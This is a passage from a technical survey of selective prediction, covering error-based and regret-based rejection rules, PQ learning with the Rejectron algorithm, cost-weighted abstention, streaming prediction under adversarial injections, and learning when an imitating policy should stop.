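To estimate the ratio, Heng and Soh divide the training inputs into those the classifier labels correctly and those it labels incorrectly. They compare the distances from a new input to its nearest neighbours in each group, using the network's internal features. A second version fits Gaussians to the two groups. They also add the margin, the gap between the two highest class scores before softmax.

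They tested these scores on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and on variants with the same labels, such as sketches. The table gives the area under the curve that plots selective risk against the share of inputs accepted, rescaled so that 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 a random one. CLIP matches images to text descriptions, and EVA is an ordinary supervised classifier.

| Score | CLIP, seven test sets | EVA, four test sets |
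|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.387 | 0.264 |
| Neighbour distance | 0.474 | 0.282 |
| Difference in neighbour distances | 0.225 | 0.188 |
| Margin | 0.200 | 0.172 |
| Difference plus margin | 0.163 | 0.166 |

Plain neighbour distance, a measure of familiarity, predicts errors worse than softmax confidence. Comparing the two groups predicts them much better than plain distance, but the margin alone still does better and needs no distances. On Amazon product reviews, the best combination scored 0.354, barely better than softmax confidence at 0.368.

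Heng and Soh mainly test changes in style rather than inputs with no valid label, although they report that their methods also did best on new classes. Far from both groups, the two neighbour distances become nearly equal and their logarithms nearly cancel, so comparing the distances gives little reason to refuse. The comparison also needs a reasonable number of training errors, and a network that fits its training data perfectly makes none.

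### Refusing where data are too few

Chow's rule assumes that the designer knows the label probabilities. With little data, a model may predict badly at x even though the best possible predictor would do well. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, base refusal on that gap, which they call regret. They start with a prior distribution over the unknown parameters and update it on the training data D. The total expected loss at x then splits into two parts,

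T(x, D) = A(x, D) + E(x, D),

where A is the expected loss of a predictor that knows the true parameters, and E is the expected regret. If refusing costs a fixed amount, the rule with the lowest expected regret predicts when E(x, D) is at most that cost and refuses otherwise.

In one regression example, inputs follow a standard normal distribution and outputs have mean 0.5x + 1 and variance 0.1 + 0.04(x + 8)². At a refusal cost of 1, the classical rule predicts only where the variance is at most 1, which is for x between −12.7 and −3.3. Fewer than one input in a thousand falls in that range, so nearly all the inputs the rule accepts are unlike the training data.

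With ten training examples and a vague prior, the expected regret is lowest near the centre of the data and grows roughly with the square of the distance from it. With the same penalty for refusing, the epistemic rule would typically predict between about −2 and 1.5, where about nine in ten inputs fall. It predicts there despite the noisy outputs because more data would not reduce the noise.

Rejecting inputs with high regret can resemble rejecting inputs with low density, but regret depends on the model. As the training sample grows, the regret in this regression goes to zero at every fixed x, since a straight line learned near 0 also holds at 1,000. With enough data, the regret rule would predict even on inputs that P practically never produces, and it would be right to if the relationship is linear. Low-density rejection would refuse those inputs however much data the designer had.

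A follow-up paper, *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026), considers a designer who wants to accept as many inputs as possible while limiting both the error and the regret on them. The optimal score is (1 − v)A + vE, where E is the true regret, A is the true value of the remaining risk, and the weight v is between one half and one. When v is one half, the score ranks inputs by total risk, as Chow's rule does for a fixed predictor. When v is one, it uses regret alone. Detecting outliers calls for a different score, the ratio p_out/p_in, which does not depend on the prediction task.

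Paplhám and colleagues compared 14 uncertainty methods on data in which several people had labelled each input, so that they could estimate the true label probabilities and hence the regret. Some methods that came top on one task came bottom on another. A good result on an outlier benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method can detect where the model has too little data to predict well.

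## Refusing when unlabelled test inputs are available

A designer who has no test inputs must guess where outliers will fall, either by choosing a measure of volume or by modelling Q. But test inputs are often available before their labels. For example, a hospital may have a month of unlabelled readings from a new clinic. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) shows how to use such inputs to decide where to refuse, without any notion of volume.

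They call the problem PQ learning. The learner receives n labelled inputs from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q, which can be any distribution. One fixed function f gives the correct label of every input, and f belongs to a known class C of classifiers. The learner returns a classifier h and an accepted region S. With high probability, two rates must be small:

- the false rejection rate;
- the share of Q that lies in S and that h labels wrongly.

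Accepting an input from Q is therefore fine if h labels it correctly. The learner may have to refuse every input from Q if P and Q don't overlap, so there is no general limit on the share of Q it refuses. However, this share exceeds the false rejection rate by at most the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one region.

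### How Rejectron chooses what to refuse

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h that makes no errors on the training data.
2. Among the classifiers in C that agree with h on every training input, find the one, c, that disagrees with h on the most test inputs not yet refused.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, refuse every input on which they disagree, including future ones, and go back to step 2.
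4. Otherwise stop, and use h to answer everywhere else.

The designer can carry out step 2 by ordinary training on an artificial dataset. This dataset contains n + 1 copies of each training input under its usual label, and one copy of each remaining test input under the opposite of h's label. The designer takes c to be the classifier in C with the fewest errors on this dataset. It never disagrees with h on a training input, because a single such disagreement adds n + 1 errors, while disagreeing with h on the test inputs removes at most n. More than a share ε of the test inputs is refused in each round, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

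### The two rules on one example

In the blood test example with clusters at −4 and 4, let C contain the threshold rules, which predict B at or above some cut-off and A below it. Suppose that among 1,000 training patients, the highest reading with condition A is −1 and the lowest with condition B is 1. Any cut-off between −1 and 1 then fits the training data. Suppose h uses 0. The test batch has 880 patients similar to those in training, 60 patients from one new clinic with readings of 0.5, and 60 from another with readings of 20.

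With ε = 0.05, Rejectron finds that a cut-off of 1 also fits the training data but changes the labels of the 60 patients at 0.5. These patients are 6 percent of the batch, which is more than ε, so Rejectron refuses readings from 0 up to 1. No other cut-off that fits the training data changes the labels of more than a few of the remaining patients, so it stops.

| Reading | Do all thresholds that fit agree? | Rejectron | Minimum-volume rule, α = 0.95 |
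|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | No | Answers A | Refuses |
| 0.5 | No | Refuses | Refuses |
| 1.5 | Yes | Answers B | Refuses |
| 20 | Yes | Answers B | Refuses |

The minimum-volume rule refuses some patients from P. For about 97 percent of them, every threshold that fits the data gives the same label, so if the true rule is a threshold, refusing them prevents no errors.

Rejectron answers at −0.5 even though the thresholds disagree there, because hardly any test patients have such readings. Refusing wherever the label is undetermined would be safer, but Kalai and Kanade note in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* that it can mean refusing every test input even when P and Q are the same. Suppose C contains the rule that always answers A and every rule that answers B at exactly one reading. If all the training patients have condition A, any new reading could be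 the one where the answer is B. But each alternative rule changes only one label in a batch of n distinct readings, so Rejectron refuses nothing unless ε is below 1/n.

Rejectron's answer at 20 depends on C. If C instead allowed condition B to occupy a bounded interval of readings, some intervals that fit the data would include 20 and others wouldn't. Rejectron would then refuse the second clinic's patients too if h's interval ended before 20. If the readings of 20 came from a broken machine, Rejectron with thresholds would still answer B, although no diagnosis is appropriate. PQ learning assumes that every input has a correct label, so it does not replace novelty rejection for inputs that have none.

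The minimum-volume rule needs a sample from P, a mass level and a measure of volume, but no labels or test inputs. Rejectron needs labels, a batch from Q, a tolerance ε and a class C that contains the true rule. It doesn't need a measure of volume, and recording the inputs on another scale doesn't affect its result as long as the designer converts the classifiers to that scale too.

### The error bound

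The limit on errors follows from the stopping rule. Since f agrees with h on the training data, it is one of the candidates in step 2. Because f disagrees with h on every input that h mislabels, Rejectron would not have stopped if h mislabelled more than a share ε of the accepted test inputs. The limit holds for any test batch, even one chosen by an adversary who knows h, f and the training data.

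For refusals, Rejectron never refuses a training input, because each c agrees with h there. At most 1/ε classifiers besides h determine the refusal region. If C has VC dimension d, such a region is unlikely to avoid all n training inputs and still hold much more than d/(nε) of P, up to logarithms. Balancing the two errors gives Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem. With probability at least 1 − η, the error on new inputs from Q is at most 2ε and the false rejection rate is at most ε, where

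ε = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/η)/n.

For thresholds, which have VC dimension 1, the formula requires about 38,000 labelled inputs and as many test inputs to guarantee at most 5 percent refusals and 10 percent errors with 95 percent confidence. A linear classifier on ten features needs about 490,000 of each. The bound is very loose in the example above. For 1,000 inputs and ε = 0.05, a related bound limits Rejectron's refusals to 44 percent of a fresh batch from P, but the region from 0 to 1 contains less than 0.1 percent of P.

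The rate √(d/n) is worse than the d/n of ordinary learning, where P and Q are the same. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid this slower rate for every class, even with unlimited unlabelled inputs. They also show that if the best classifier in C mislabels 1 percent of each distribution, no learner can always keep both error and refusals below 3.5 percent.

#### Experiments with handwritten letters

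A second version, URejectron, looks for pairs of classifiers that agree on the training inputs and disagree on many test inputs. It chooses the accepted region without labels and works with more than two classes, but it may refuse more inputs than necessary.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a single round of the method, which amounts to training a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs and refusing the inputs that look most like test inputs. The training data were eight lowercase letters. In one test, half the test batch was capitals. In the other, half was thousands of nearly identical copies of a few letters that the letter classifier had got wrong. With a suitable cut-off, the method made few errors and few false refusals in both tests.

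SelectiveNet, a refusal method trained without test inputs, had an error rate of only 0.81 percent on the batch with capitals but failed on the repeated letters. Any rule fixed in advance has this weakness, because an adversary who finds one input that the model accepts but gets wrong can repeat it.

Goldwasser and colleagues caution against using PQ learning to make up for training data that underrepresent some groups of people. They consider it better to collect more representative data, because refusing to predict more often for those groups can also harm them.

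### Putting a price on refusal

Kalai and Kanade replace the two separate limits with one average loss, in which each error costs 1 and each refusal costs a fixed amount τ. Let V be the set of classifiers that fit the training data, and let a_i be the probability of refusing test input x_i. Their method chooses the a_i to minimise

max over g in V of (1/n) Σ [ τa_i + (1 − a_i)·|g(x_i) − h(x_i)| ].

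This is the worst loss the learner could incur if any classifier in V might be the true one. The formula contains only known quantities, so the learner can solve the problem without knowing P, Q or f.

For example, suppose 60 test patients have readings of −0.5, another 60 have 0.5, and h has its cut-off at 0. A single threshold can differ from h on only one side of 0, so answering everyone causes at most 60 errors. Refusing all 120 carries a penalty of 120τ, so it is worthwhile only if τ is below one half.

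The expected loss is at most

τ·TV(P, Q) + 2d log₂(3n)/n,

where TV is the total variation distance. For thresholds with n = 1,000, τ = 0.1 and a distance of 0.1, this is 0.033. When P and Q are the same, only the second term remains, and it matches the usual rate for ordinary learning. The method avoids the √(d/n) lower bound because it doesn't separately limit refusals on P.

Total variation can exaggerate the need to refuse. If P is uniform from 0 to 1 and Q is uniform from 0 to 0.5, the distance is 0.5, but h's error rate on Q is at most twice its error rate on P, so answering everything may give the lowest total loss. Kalai and Kanade prove a sharper bound that accounts for this. They also give an efficient algorithm for linear regression.

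### Efficient algorithms

Rejectron has to find the classifier with the fewest errors on an arbitrary dataset, which is NP-hard for many simple classes. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) shows that a weaker learner is enough, one that only has to tolerate label noise in one direction. The paper's algorithm separates the inputs that h labels 0 from those it labels 1, then looks within each group for test inputs that are clearly distinguishable from training inputs. Kalai and Kanade also prove that PQ learning is at least as hard as this one-sided problem.

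Stronger assumptions about P make the problem easier. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) assumes that training inputs are Gaussian or uniform on a hypercube. Its method finds a low-degree polynomial whose average square is far larger on the test inputs than under P, and refuses the inputs where the polynomial is largest. Almost all of those inputs are outliers, so the method rarely refuses inputs drawn from P. For linear classifiers on d Gaussian features, it runs in time d^O(log 1/ε), whereas every earlier algorithm took time exponential in some power of d.

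The same paper covers learners that either answer on the whole test set or reject all of it. Earlier efficient versions could reject a test set after a tiny shift. The new ones are "tolerant", meaning that they accept if the total variation distance between the training and test distributions is at most about ε.

Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, also use h's predictions when they look for suspicious polynomials. With uniform training inputs, this reduces the running time for learning an "or" of s "and" conditions from about d^√s to d^O(log² s).

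Some assumption of this kind is probably necessary. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that without assumptions on P, refusing individual inputs is computationally no harder than accepting or rejecting the whole test set. Both are therefore hard even for linear classifiers, under standard conjectures. The difficulty disappears for linear classifiers if the learner can obtain labels for inputs it chooses before it receives the test set.

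### Inputs that arrive one at a time

When inputs arrive in a stream, the learner must decide whether to refuse each one before it has a batch. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) introduced a model in which some inputs come from P and an adversary can inject any number of others, all correctly labelled. The learner is penalized for every wrong answer and for every refusal of an input from P. It is not penalized for refusing an injected input, but it never finds out which inputs were injected.

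A learner that knows P can do very well. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, measure the remaining uncertainty with a single number, the potential. For thresholds, the potential is 1 + βρ, where ρ is the share of P whose label is still undetermined and β is a constant the designer chooses. The learner refuses if the potential would stay large after either label. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave the larger potential, so a mistake reduces the potential by at least a quarter.

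The learner guesses while the undetermined range holds a sizeable share of P, because a mistake then narrows the range considerably. It refuses only when the range holds less than 1/β of P, because a reading there is then more likely to be an injection.

The potential starts at no more than (1 + β)^d and never falls below 1, so there are at most d ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3) mistakes. The expected number of false refusals over T rounds is at most 2T/β. For thresholds over a million rounds with β = T, there are at most 48 mistakes and, on average, at most two false refusals.

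Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, prove that if the learner doesn't know P, its mistakes and false refusals together can be of order √T, even for a class of VC dimension 1. In their construction, the stream has about √T blocks, each with its own distribution, only one of which is P. The learner can't tell which, so it can't know when a refusal will count as false.

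Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first algorithm for every class of finite VC dimension, with a combined error of about T^(3/4). Blanchard and colleagues then gave a learner that, for any exponent a from 0 up to 1, makes on the order of T^a mistakes and dT^(1−a) false refusals. No learner can do better on every class. These results require the adversary to fix the injections in advance. Against an adversary who reacts to the learner, the guarantees cover only some classes, including linear classifiers.

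### Learning when to stop

A robot or self-driving car makes a sequence of decisions, each of which affects what it encounters next. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to a learner that imitates an expert making such decisions. The learner has recordings of the situations the expert faced and the actions the expert took in a training environment, but only of the situations in a test environment. For example, dashcam footage from a new city shows where an expert drove but not the steering commands.

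The SeqRejectron algorithm picks one policy that fits the recorded actions and a small set of other policies, called validators, that also fit them. The learner follows the first policy and stops as soon as any validator would act differently.

Symmetry explains why a few validators are enough. If the designer draws K validators and one rival policy from the same distribution, the rival has at most a 1/(K + 1) chance of being the only one to disagree first. A minimax argument then gives a way to choose validators that works against every policy that fits, including the expert's own.

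For deterministic policies, the chance of stopping in the training environment shrinks like √(log |Π|/n), up to logarithmic factors, where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. The extra cost before stopping in the test environment, as a share of the maximum cost, shrinks at the same rate. Neither bound grows separately with the number of steps. Running Rejectron independently at each step would need a number of recordings that grows with the square of the number of steps.

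Stochastic policies need more data, because small differences from the expert can accumulate without any single step looking wrong. For these policies, SeqRejectron stops when the total difference passes a limit. Even for a single decision, the number of labelled examples must grow at least as fast as 1/ε³, compared with 1/ε² for deterministic policies.

The basic guarantee covers only costs before the learner stops, so a car could satisfy it by handing over control just before an unavoidable crash. For random policies, Goel and colleagues therefore also bound the cost of the whole journey when the expert takes over where the learner stops.
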